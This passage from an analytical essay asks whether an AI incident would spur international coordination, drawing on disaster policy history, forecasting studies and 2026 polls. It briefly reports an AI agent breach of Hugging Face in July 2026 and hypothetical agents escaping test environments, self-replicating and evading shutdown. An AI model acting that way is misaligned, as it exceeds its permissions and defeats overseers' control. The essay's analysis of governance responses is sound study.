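If AI improves in many small steps, there may be no single event to interpret. Rachit Dubey and colleagues studied a similar problem in climate change, where slow warming causes little alarm. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), they compare two ways of showing people the same trend.

Participants read about a fictional town and saw either a chart of its winter temperatures over the years or a chart showing whether its lake had frozen each winter. The trend was equally strong in both sets of data. Among 799 participants, those who saw the yes-or-no lake chart rated climate change's effect on the town 0.40 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). This moderate effect means that a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about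 61% of the time.

*Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' account of the project, adds that people who saw the lake chart thought the temperature had changed more. The pattern was similar with real data. In follow-up experiments with 398 people, those who saw yes-or-no data more often perceived a sudden shift and agreed more closely on when it had happened. The researchers call this perceived shift an illusion because the underlying trend had no sudden shift.

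The experiments show that presentation affects how large a change seems. They did not test the idea that inspired the project, that people reset their idea of "normal" every few years, although some people cite them as proof of it. Each participant saw many years of data at once, whereas habituation happens to people as they live through those years. The experiments also do not show that a more striking chart leads anyone to act.

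For AI, the equivalent of the temperature chart is a benchmark score that rises a little with each new model. The equivalent of the frozen lake would be a yearly record of whether any AI system had broken into a company's network without being told to. Dubey's *How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home* recommends familiar yes-or-no markers, such as whether a city had a white Christmas. But whoever chooses the marker also chooses when the apparent jump occurs. A campaigner could pick one that had just changed, and a company could pick one that would stay "no" for years.

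### Experiments with AI incidents

A brief search found no controlled experiments from 2025 or 2026 that show people an AI incident, or evidence of a model misbehaving, and then measure their concern or support for policy. The closest studies test other influences on opinion.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI risks on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers work for organizations that want to mobilize the public, which gives them a practical interest in the answer but no obvious reason to prefer this one. They also report that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through several prominent warnings from experts and rose only in late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked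 to chatbots. People were reacting to real incidents, but without a comparison group nobody can say how much of the rise the incidents caused. The harm involved is also quite different from losing control of AI.

Arguments can also change minds, at least briefly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most, which suggests that the newcomers Elmore wants to prepare for a warning can be persuaded. But the audience had chosen to attend, and half of them already put the risk at 50% or more.

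*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is an experiment in seven countries that varied the features of proposed regulations to see which ones people preferred. Support for regulating AI was strong in all seven countries, and stronger among people who thought AI very risky. This is consistent with the idea that an alarming incident would increase support, but the researchers did not test this by trying to alarm participants.

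Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by giving randomly chosen groups different accounts of the same incident, crediting either luck or good monitoring for preventing harm. They could then measure support for particular policies immediately and again some weeks later. Until someone does this, predictions about how the public will react to an AI near miss rest mainly on evidence from hurricanes.

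### From students to governments

In the threshold games, the most a player could lose to the disaster was €20 or about $36, depending on the game, and the rules never changed. All players had equal resources and could see afterwards exactly what everyone had paid. Governments differ in power, answer to domestic interests and can conceal what they are doing, which probably makes cooperation harder. But they have years to negotiate, and they can punish one another, which the players could not. The success rates are therefore poor guides to any real value of q. The underlying incentive should apply better to governments, because it depends on whether one party's restraint visibly makes a difference.

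AI resembles the uncertain versions of the game at best. The students facing the widest range at least knew its limits and the odds within it. For AI, nobody has established which quantity to measure (computing power, some set of abilities or the freedom people give to AI systems), and many informed people doubt that a threshold exists. The game also leaves out the prize for finishing first, which drives competition in the race models described earlier. Even an incident such as the July 2026 breach reveals very little about how much further development can safely go.

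Governments could agree on a threshold, such as a limit on the computing power used in training. If Dubey's results apply, a clear yes-or-no limit would make violations easy to notice, but it would not restrain anyone by itself. The known threshold worked in the game because crossing it automatically cost every player €15, whereas exceeding a negotiated limit has no automatic consequence for a developer.

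Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threat of a natural catastrophe is too uncertain to deter countries from holding back, they have to impose penalties themselves, as the Montreal Protocol on ozone did with trade restrictions. By the game's figures, if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips and everyone else contributes in full, a player gains at most €8 by holding back. A fine of slightly more than €8 would remove the temptation even if nobody knew where the threshold was. If that holds for AI, an agreement with penalties could produce some of the cooperation people expect from a clear warning. Countries could negotiate one before any warning came, but they would first have to agree to be fined.

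## What past disasters and near misses led to

The main evidence about q, the chance that a timely warning produces effective coordination, is how governments have responded to frightening events unrelated to AI. Some disasters led to treaties within months, while others just as severe led to very little.

### How an event becomes a policy

The best-known account of policy change comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* examined how the American government takes up some issues and neglects others. Kingdon described three "streams" that run largely independently. In the problem stream, officials, reporters and the public come to see some condition as a problem. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often for years before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood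 and the strength of interest groups. When the three meet, a policy window opens, but people Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs still have to connect them.

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that a solution may have to exist before a problem becomes urgent, because attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch. They add that most policy windows close before anyone uses them. Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*, a guide for campaigners, advises against paying only for research that defines a problem, because a problem with a proposal attached has a better chance. A warning shot supplies the problem, but on Kingdon's account q depends at least as much on the proposals and the politics.

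The theory explains past events more easily than it predicts future ones. A historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and favourable politics behind a reform that passed, or find that one of the three was missing when a reform failed. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as a theory of policymaking under ambiguity, when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. That fits AI well, but the theory doesn't help predict which interpretation will win.

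Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied the events themselves. He defined a "focusing event" as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. Many warning shots would fit this definition, but even an alarming escape by a model would not if only its developer's staff knew about it.

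Birkland's 1997 book compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, greater damage and more news coverage were associated with more attention to the problems an event revealed, but what followed varied substantially with the internal politics of each field. His 2006 book proposed that governments learn by accumulating experience over several disasters. If so, anyone whose plan relies on one decisive AI incident is counting on something unusual.

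### Five cases

| Event | What people blamed | What was ready | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Superpower confrontation and slow communication | Test-ban talks, under way since 1958 | Hotline and partial test ban within ten months |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Operators, the plant's owner and the regulator | A national regulator with power over every plant | Domestic reform, no treaty |
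| Ozone hole, 1985 | Industrial chemicals called CFCs | A framework treaty, a UN agency and likely substitutes | Montreal Protocol in 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Soviet operators, reactor design and secrecy | An international agency with draft guidelines | Two conventions in five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | A tsunami, the plant's owner and Japanese regulators | The same agency and several treaties | A non-binding action plan |

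The three nuclear accidents make the best comparison because the technology and the main international body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), were the same each time.

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling, operators made the problem worse, and part of the core melted. Hardly any radiation escaped, but around 140,000 people left the area. Officials had contradicted one another, and a film about a similar accident and its cover-up had opened 12 days earlier. The regulator tightened operator training and emergency planning. Within nine months the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and lets companies compare their performance. Utilities cancelled many planned reactors, but rising costs had already led them to cancel some before the accident.

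Other governments studied the accident and revised their own rules, but nobody negotiated a treaty, because the United States could correct the faults alone. The IAEA began offering voluntary inspections in 1982 and then published non-binding guidelines on sharing information and giving help after an accident.

Those guidelines became useful in April 1986, when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. The Soviet government admitted this only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. Fallout reached much of Europe. By September, governments had adopted two binding conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and the other on providing assistance. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026), a report on how a crisis might enable global AI governance, says Cold War tensions had previously blocked such conventions. The IAEA could move fast because it had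 experts and drafts, and the Soviet Union was a member.

The 1986 conventions that followed Chernobyl required very little, although people who expect a warning shot to work often cite the accident. The conventions did not oblige anyone to build or run a reactor more safely. The treaty on reactor safety, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, came only in 1994 and relies mainly on countries reviewing one another's reports. The last reactor at Chernobyl ran until 2000. If AI followed the same course, governments might agree within months to report serious incidents, but take most of a decade to agree on weak rules about development.

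Fukushima had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA had grown stronger in between. Yet governments adopted only an action plan, and in 2015 they rejected a proposal to amend the 1994 convention and issued a non-binding declaration instead. Much less radiation had reached other countries, and governments could blame the accident on an exceptional tsunami and a badly protected plant. Germany, which has no comparable tsunami risk, decided within three months to close all its reactors. A warning can therefore drastically change one country's policy while barely affecting international law.

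After Chernobyl, nuclear operators worldwide formed an association modelled on an American institute founded in response to Three Mile Island. Small warnings may make people complacent, as the research on near misses suggests, but they can also lead people to create organizations that make a better response possible next time.

The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging case. Governments have since phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels. But the discovery of the ozone hole contributed less to this than people tend to assume. Chemists had proposed in 1974 that CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone, and the United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, about two months before British scientists published the discovery. AI Impacts, a research project that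 has compiled a list of historical warning signs, nevertheless lists both the convention and the Montreal Protocol as results of the discovery.

The ozone hole made the problem urgent as other obstacles to a treaty were easing. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, expected to profit from substitutes and dropped its opposition. The Reagan administration, usually hostile to regulation, came to favour a strong treaty, partly because Secretary of State George Shultz accepted the science. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme, brokered compromises. The first version of the Montreal Protocol required only partial cuts, and governments tightened it later. They signed it before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole, so agreement did not require conclusive proof of the cause. This case supports early collective action at least as well as it supports waiting.

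American and Soviet leaders recognized the Cuban missile crisis as a near miss. They had come close to nuclear war while their messages took hours to arrive. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct line to speed up communication, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The crisis was only part of the reason for the treaty, since fear of radioactive fallout had been building for years. These steps prepared the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first limits on strategic weapons in 1972. But most of the danger remained, and the Soviet arsenal grew from a few thousand warheads to about 40,000 by 1986.

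### COVID-19

COVID-19 is evidence that a disaster may not make governments act sensibly. It killed millions and affected every country. Scientists had predicted something like it for decades, and a UN agency already existed to deal with pandemics.

Earlier outbreaks had also served as warnings. SARS spread to several continents in 2003, and an international effort contained it within four months. In 2005, governments revised the International Health Regulations to strengthen the duty to report outbreaks. After the World Health Organization (WHO) was late to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014, experts called for better coordination, but no new binding agreement followed.

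Scientists cooperated well once the Covid-19 pandemic began, sharing genetic data almost immediately and producing vaccines within a year. Governments did worse, and COVAX, a scheme to distribute vaccines fairly, fell short largely because rich countries had bought up much of the supply. Their governments understood the danger but put their own citizens first, so a clearer warning would not have helped.

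The main international response to COVID-19 is the Pandemic Agreement, which governments decided to negotiate in December 2021 and adopted on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but WHO has no power to enforce it and the United States is not taking part. Negotiators left the hardest question to an annex, which would set up a system for "pathogen access and benefit sharing". Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return would get fair access to the resulting vaccines and treatments. The agreement is not in force, because countries cannot sign it until they have adopted the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it.

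Governments had planned to finish the annex by May 2026, but WHO (2026) announced on 1 May that they needed more time. In September, one of the agreement's architects warned against further delay, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported that a few delegations considered the stakes too high to rush. Delegates moved closer to agreement at the September meeting but still had not settled basic matters such as what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and which laboratories and databases should take part. In November, France's global health ambassador, Anne-Claire Amprou, joined the body running the talks, as Cullinan (2026) reported in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. The agreement still binds no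 government seven years after the first cases, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the current target for submitting the annex.

Amending existing rules was faster. In 2024, governments adopted further changes to the International Health Regulations, including a new top alert level called a "pandemic emergency", and the changes took effect in most countries in September 2025.

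American policy on gain-of-function research, which Soares treated as the easy test that governments failed, has changed more. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a permanent policy. They took more than 14 months, and the White House approved the policy on 20 July 2026 to replace rules from 2024, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit federal prohibition.

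The policy is fairly strict. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, lists some of the seven kinds of research that can no longer receive federal money. They include making a pathogen more transmissible or better at evading the immune system, reviving extinct pathogens such as the 1918 influenza virus, and creating "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules. An independent board, rather than the agency paying for the work, will review doubtful projects. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new federal life-science grants for up to five years.

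The gain-of-function policy also has large gaps. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the policy, which was due to start in mid-November, covers only federally supported work. Officials have promised to explore ways to manage privately funded research. Some people who want tighter control dislike the policy's wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, said in an article reprinted by Huxiu that the policy could turn out to be too loose or too strict. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology thinks the policy will leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

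These measures show that governments learned something, but they are much weaker evidence that governments can respond in time. The White House responded faster to smaller scares in 2014, after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. Although nobody had fallen ill, it took about four months to pause funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in 2017. After COVID-19, a stricter rule took more than six years.

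One reason for the delay is that scientists and governments still disagree about where the virus came from. The administration that issued the 2025 order had already endorsed the laboratory explanation, which shows that a government can act on its own view without a consensus. But countries that do not share that view have little reason to follow, and a later administration could reverse the policy.

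In other ways, American preparedness got worse. Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) called in September for the White House to restore its capacity to handle biological threats. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that the administration, which had earlier cut biosecurity work, is reviving it out of fear that AI could help attackers, not because of lessons from the pandemic. A disaster can also make people trust the remedy less. Measles vaccination among American children starting school fell from about 95% to 92.5% in five years. Yudkowsky exaggerated the change when he complained, in a remark quoted in the comments on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, that after the pandemic about half the United States no longer wanted vaccines.

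How long a treaty takes matters more than what it contains when choosing between acting early and waiting. If the decisive period for AI lasts two or three years, a treaty that takes seven years to be ready for signing would come too late to make much difference.

### Five conditions for an international agreement

Ben Norman compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 and concluded that a warning is more likely to lead to an international agreement when five conditions hold:

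- An established institution has the expertise and standing to bring countries together and draft an agreement.
- The cause of the harm is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The main countries' political interests point the same way.
- A workable solution already exists.

Three Mile Island failed mainly on the condition of cross-border harm, and COVID-19 on attribution and politics. Norman drew the conditions from these cases, so they are bound to fit. Applying them to other events is a fairer test. Chatham House cites two, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, as evidence that lasting rules usually follow a failure.

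| Condition | Financial crisis | WannaCry |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | Yes: the Basel Committee, which sets bank standards, and the G20 | Partly: a UN group of government experts |
| Clear cause | Disputed, though most agreed that banks had too little capital | Yes: several governments blamed North Korea within months |
| Cross-border harm | Yes | Yes, in about 150 countries |
| Aligned politics | Mostly | No |
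| Solution | Yes: stricter versions of existing rules | A software fix, but no agreed rules for states |
| Result | New global standards within about two years | No new agreement |

During the financial crisis, governments set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009 to watch for risks to the whole system. In 2010 the Basel Committee agreed on the standards known as Basel III, which more than doubled the core capital that banks must hold against losses. Neither was created by treaty, and banks had until 2019 to comply fully with Basel III. People never agreed on who was to blame for the crisis, and the official American inquiry split largely along party lines when it reported in January 2011. Regulators had already settled the new standards by then, because they needed to agree only that banks with more capital would be safer.

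WannaCry locked the files of more than 200,000 computers, demanded payment, and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Chatham House credits it with stronger national cyber agencies and clearer norms about what states may do. But the UN expert group on those norms broke up without a consensus report in June 2017, about a month after the attack. A few days later, a more destructive attack, NotPetya, used the same software weakness, which Microsoft had issued a fix for in March. The tool that exploited the weakness came from the US National Security Agency, which had lost control of it. Several governments wanted to keep their own such tools, which made an agreement to give them up unlikely.

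Norman's conditions fit both cases reasonably well, since they would have favoured an agreement after the bank failures but not after WannaCry. But shared interests seem to have mattered more than a clear cause, because new bank rules followed even though the cause of the failures was disputed, while WannaCry led to no rules for cyberattacks despite having a clear culprit. An AI incident would probably resemble WannaCry more than the bank failures, because the governments that would have to agree on limits also want the capability that caused the harm.

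### Strong responses to the wrong problem

Counting agreements can also mislead, because a forceful response may fail to address the cause or may make something else worse. Birkland's *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* examines US emergency management policy after 11 September 2001. Emergency services had coped reasonably well that day, given the scale of the attacks. The failures were in areas such as intelligence and immigration control. Yet Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into the new Department of Homeland Security and left out the FBI and CIA, which had a better chance of preventing an attack.

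The new department concentrated on terrorism and emergency response, and neglected measures such as building codes and keeping houses off flood plains, which limit the damage from natural disasters. The federal government also imposed its plans on local officials, who do most of the work. Small cities received money for equipment while New York and Washington got too little. In 2005 Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed New Orleans, and federal help was slow to arrive.

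Birkland blames the attacks for only part of this. The Bush administration had cancelled a programme to reduce disaster damage before they happened, and Katrina might have overwhelmed even a well-run agency. But the government responded to this second failure with more of the same central control, again writing a national plan with almost no input from state and local emergency managers.

The same thing could happen after an AI incident. If AI agents broke out of a test environment, a government might create a large agency to defend computer networks but do nothing about the training of more capable agents. Someone estimating q from the historical record might count this as a success because it was a major reform.

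### Why the famous cases are a poor sample

A handful of cases cannot establish which conditions matter. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and the cases here cover only a few. The conditions also overlap, since a strong institution makes it easier to establish a cause and prepare a solution. Norman offers the conditions as a rough guide, not a predictive model. Chernobyl may not even be a warning shot in the strict sense, because it was close to the worst possible reactor accident.

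The sample is also biased toward famous cases. Writers on AI discuss Chernobyl and the ozone hole partly because action followed. Suppose 100 serious warnings occurred and 10 led to an agreement. If historians remember 9 of those 10 but only 9 of the 90 that did not, half of the remembered warnings will have led to an agreement, compared with 10% of all warnings.

Ignored warnings sometimes come to light, usually because a disaster followed. One that hardly anyone would otherwise have heard of came in September 1977, when a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the mistake in time. An engineer at the company that had designed the reactor wrote memos urging clearer instructions for operators. The advice did not reach Three Mile Island, where a valve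 of the same kind stuck open 18 months later and operators made the same mistake.

Most lists of famous cases also leave out slow or repeated harms. AI Impacts found mixed evidence that extreme weather makes people more concerned about climate change, and even less clear evidence that it changes policy. If AI causes many moderate incidents rather than a single shocking one, extreme weather may be a closer parallel than Chernobyl.

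### Agreements reached without a disaster

Chatham House argues that lasting international rules seldom come from foresight alone. Two treaties from the height of the Cold War are important exceptions, because countries signed them before anyone had fought over the places they cover. In 1959 twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military activity on the continent, freezes territorial claims and lets members inspect one another's bases. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon.

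Biologists provide an example closer to AI research. In 1974 leading scientists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, although no accident had happened. They met at Asilomar in California the next year to discuss safeguards, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976. NIH (2026) did not propose a replacement until this August.

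Agreeing on rules before a disaster does not guarantee that countries will follow them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was one such agreement, but it had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing.

Most of these agreements restricted things that few people yet depended on. No country had a valuable business in Antarctica or a military base on the Moon, and the biologists expected to resume most of their work once they had safeguards. Very powerful AI is similar in that nobody has built it yet. But companies and governments are already spending enormous sums to build it, so they would give up far more by holding back than countries did by agreeing to leave Antarctica alone.

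## Forecasts and opinion surveys about AI incidents

Past disasters show how governments reacted to dangers other than AI. Forecasts and opinion surveys are about AI itself, but they record only what people expect and say they want.

### Forecasters who disagreed about the danger

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out what would change informed people's minds about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. It recruited 22 people who disagreed about that chance, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

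Eleven participants were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in an earlier tournament. Nine of them were "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of prediction. The other eleven, who were concerned about the risk, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy. The two groups argued online for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side. In these calls, they summarized each other's views and looked for questions, usually ones that would be resolved by 2030, whose answers would change their minds.

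Each side learned to state the other's arguments well, but hardly anyone was persuaded. The median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited how governments and the public were responding to AI after GPT-4's release.

The project produced about 250 ideas for questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on each of four questions, most of them reworked versions of the best. They estimated how likely an event was and how they would rate the risk if it happened. The researchers then ranked the questions by how much the answer would change a forecast on average, so a question about a shocking event ranked low if participants thought the event almost impossible.

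| Event by 2030 | Time spent | Chance of the event: concerned / sceptics | Risk of catastrophe if it happens: concerned / sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI disaster with over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage | 10 minutes | 17% / 3% | 32% / 0.25% |
| Two AI disasters, the second much larger | 10 minutes | 9% / 0.2% | 37% / 0.32% |
| The same two disasters | 1 hour | 5% / 0.25% | 17% / 1.3% |
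| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1 hour | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |

In the escalating series, the first disaster had to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage within three days. The second had to occur within three years of the first and kill at least 100,000 people or do $10 billion of damage. Terrorists using AI to make a far deadlier weapon would count, as would an AI acting on its own.

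If this series of disasters happened, the sceptics' median estimate would rise from 0.10% to 0.32%, according to their answers after ten minutes' thought, or to 1.3%, according to their answers after an hour. One forum post about warning shots quotes the study as showing a rise to only 0.25%, but that figure comes from the question about a single disaster. The 1.3% is still small, but it is thirteen times their starting estimate. Evidence of that strength would take someone who began at 25% to about 81%. The sceptics therefore did respond to the disasters, but they started from a very low estimate, and many of them thought it would be extremely hard for anything to kill everyone. The disasters could also qualify by causing economic damage without any deaths, which makes a modest reaction more reasonable.

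### Why a warning may not produce agreement

The sceptics thought the escalating disasters so unlikely that, on average, they expected learning whether they had happened to change their forecast very little. This is partly because someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher. A plan that relies on disasters to persuade such people depends on events they consider very unlikely. Even the concerned group gave a single large disaster by 2030 only a 17% chance. If nothing smaller counted as a warning, w would be 0.17, which is too low to justify waiting in the simple model's first example, even if a response were certain.

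If the disasters happened, the two sides would still be far apart, at 17% and 1.3% on the one-hour forecasts or 37% and 0.32% on the ten-minute ones. By the study's measure, which also accounts for how likely the disasters are, learning whether they happen would reduce disagreement between a typical pair by about 1% on the ten-minute forecasts and increase it by about 1% on the one-hour ones.

The question that reduced disagreement most was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. In one typical pair, a concerned forecaster and a sceptic began 22.7 percentage points apart. A positive finding would widen the gap to about 30 points, because the concerned forecaster would move much further than the sceptic.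 Without such a finding, the gap would narrow to about 19 points. On average the pair would end up only 1.2 points closer, and they would converge only if there were no such finding.

Each group also gave great weight to its own peers' views. Sceptics would raise their estimate to 1% if the typical superforecaster put the risk at 5% or more, but their estimate would not move if well-known alignment researchers greatly changed their minds. The concerned group would cut its estimate to 6% if those researchers halved theirs. An incident might therefore persuade sceptics mainly by first persuading a few people they already trust.

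However, the two sides may not need to agree on the probability for there to be a response. Several sceptics were worried even by their own low estimates, and one argued that governments should react the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity as to a 25% chance. If other sceptics think like that, q could be fairly high despite the disagreement.

### How far to trust forecasts from 2023

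The study included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, and records what they thought in spring 2023. The forecasts may look newer than they are because a journal version, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, was published in 2025. In the earlier tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. People surprised by such progress may now answer the questions about disasters differently.

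Comparable forecasts from later years are hard to find from either the institute or the forecasting site Metaculus. The institute has since asked a panel of experts to choose between slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030. Their answers are useful for judging how soon powerful AI might arrive, but of little use for predicting how anyone would react to an accident.

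*Why They Disagree* (December 2025) attributes about 40% of the roots of disagreement over existential risk to different causal models (beliefs about what leads to what), 26% to differing forecasts and only 19% to disputed facts. An incident mainly supplies facts, so it settles a dispute about causes only if it shows the causal chain at work, as an AI that resisted being switched off might.

The 2023 participants also forecast what governments would do by 2030. Both groups doubted that countries would enforce an international pause of six months or more (5% among the concerned and 3% among sceptics). They disagreed widely about whether the United States would require tests before companies deployed AI systems, with the concerned group at 80% and sceptics at 10%. The concerned group gave a 25% chance, and sceptics 15%, that there would be an international body on AI safety standards that included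 both the United States and China and understood existential risk.

These forecasts cover futures both with and without a disaster, so none of them is an estimate of q. Estimating q would require asking how likely a pause is if a particular incident happens. The quick answers also look unstable. Sceptics first gave a 15% chance that the United States would adopt at least four of twelve policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser. When they spent about an hour on a stricter version of the question, which required five, their median rose to 50%.

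### Polls before and after July 2026

Most Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of adults held this view in a survey of 17–23 February. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that the share was 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll in May.

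The figures from after the breach are no higher. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-September that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, and 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

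Differences between pollsters are large enough to hide a real change of several points, so these results do not show that opinion stood still or that it fell after May. The pollsters used different wording and samples, and Pew let people answer "not sure", which 16% did. Among those who expressed a view to Pew, 75% said "too quickly", compared with about 65% in the AP-NORC poll.

Repeating a survey question avoids most of these problems. In a poll released on 30 September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected the reverse. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as little changed from March. One poll preceded the breach and the other followed it, but the question concerns daily life, and someone could find a chatbot useful while worrying about what AI agents might do to a power grid.

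Fear of catastrophe seems to have grown more, at least in some groups. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on a poll conducted on 18–21 September. Quinnipiac found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but a single figure can't show whether that concern has risen.

Even a clear rise in September would not show that the breach caused it, because industry leaders also issued prominent warnings that month, and some were calling for a slowdown. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that one poll followed those warnings. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* likewise refers to a series of warnings that week. The breach may have prompted some of these warnings and so influenced the public partly through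 them. Separating the two influences would have required a poll in late July or August.

Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reported on 18 August that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, but the interviews probably took place before the breach. The survey had 3,488 respondents, the same number as the survey of 22–28 June used in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also provides a baseline, because it asked about 1,300 adults the same core questions in February–March and again between 16 June and 19 July. The second round ended two days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach.

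These polls cannot show whether the concern lasted. Measuring that would require asking the same question before July, in September and again some months later.

### A widening partisan gap

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Over three years of new models, incidents and expert warnings, concern rose by 19 points among liberals but barely changed among conservatives. In YouGov's poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

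The partisan divide is narrower on some questions. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and majorities in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control. The parties disagreed more about competing with China and growing the economy, which Republicans rated higher. A new incident might therefore lead both parties to support keeping AI under control but divide them over slowing it down, especially while a Republican president opposes a slowdown.

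### From concern to a response

People can be concerned about AI without making it a priority. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same about protecting workers, and they did not have to choose between the two. Gallup's question is a stricter test of priority because it asks people to name the country's most important problem. In 2023, both groups of forecasters gave only a 5% chance that at least 15% of Americans would name AI in 2030.

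The kind of harm people fear also affects which response they would support. Quinnipiac found that 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. An incident like the July breach is an example of the second kind of harm.

In the same poll, 86% of Americans wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Campaigners for a complete halt would still have to persuade many people who already favour regulation.

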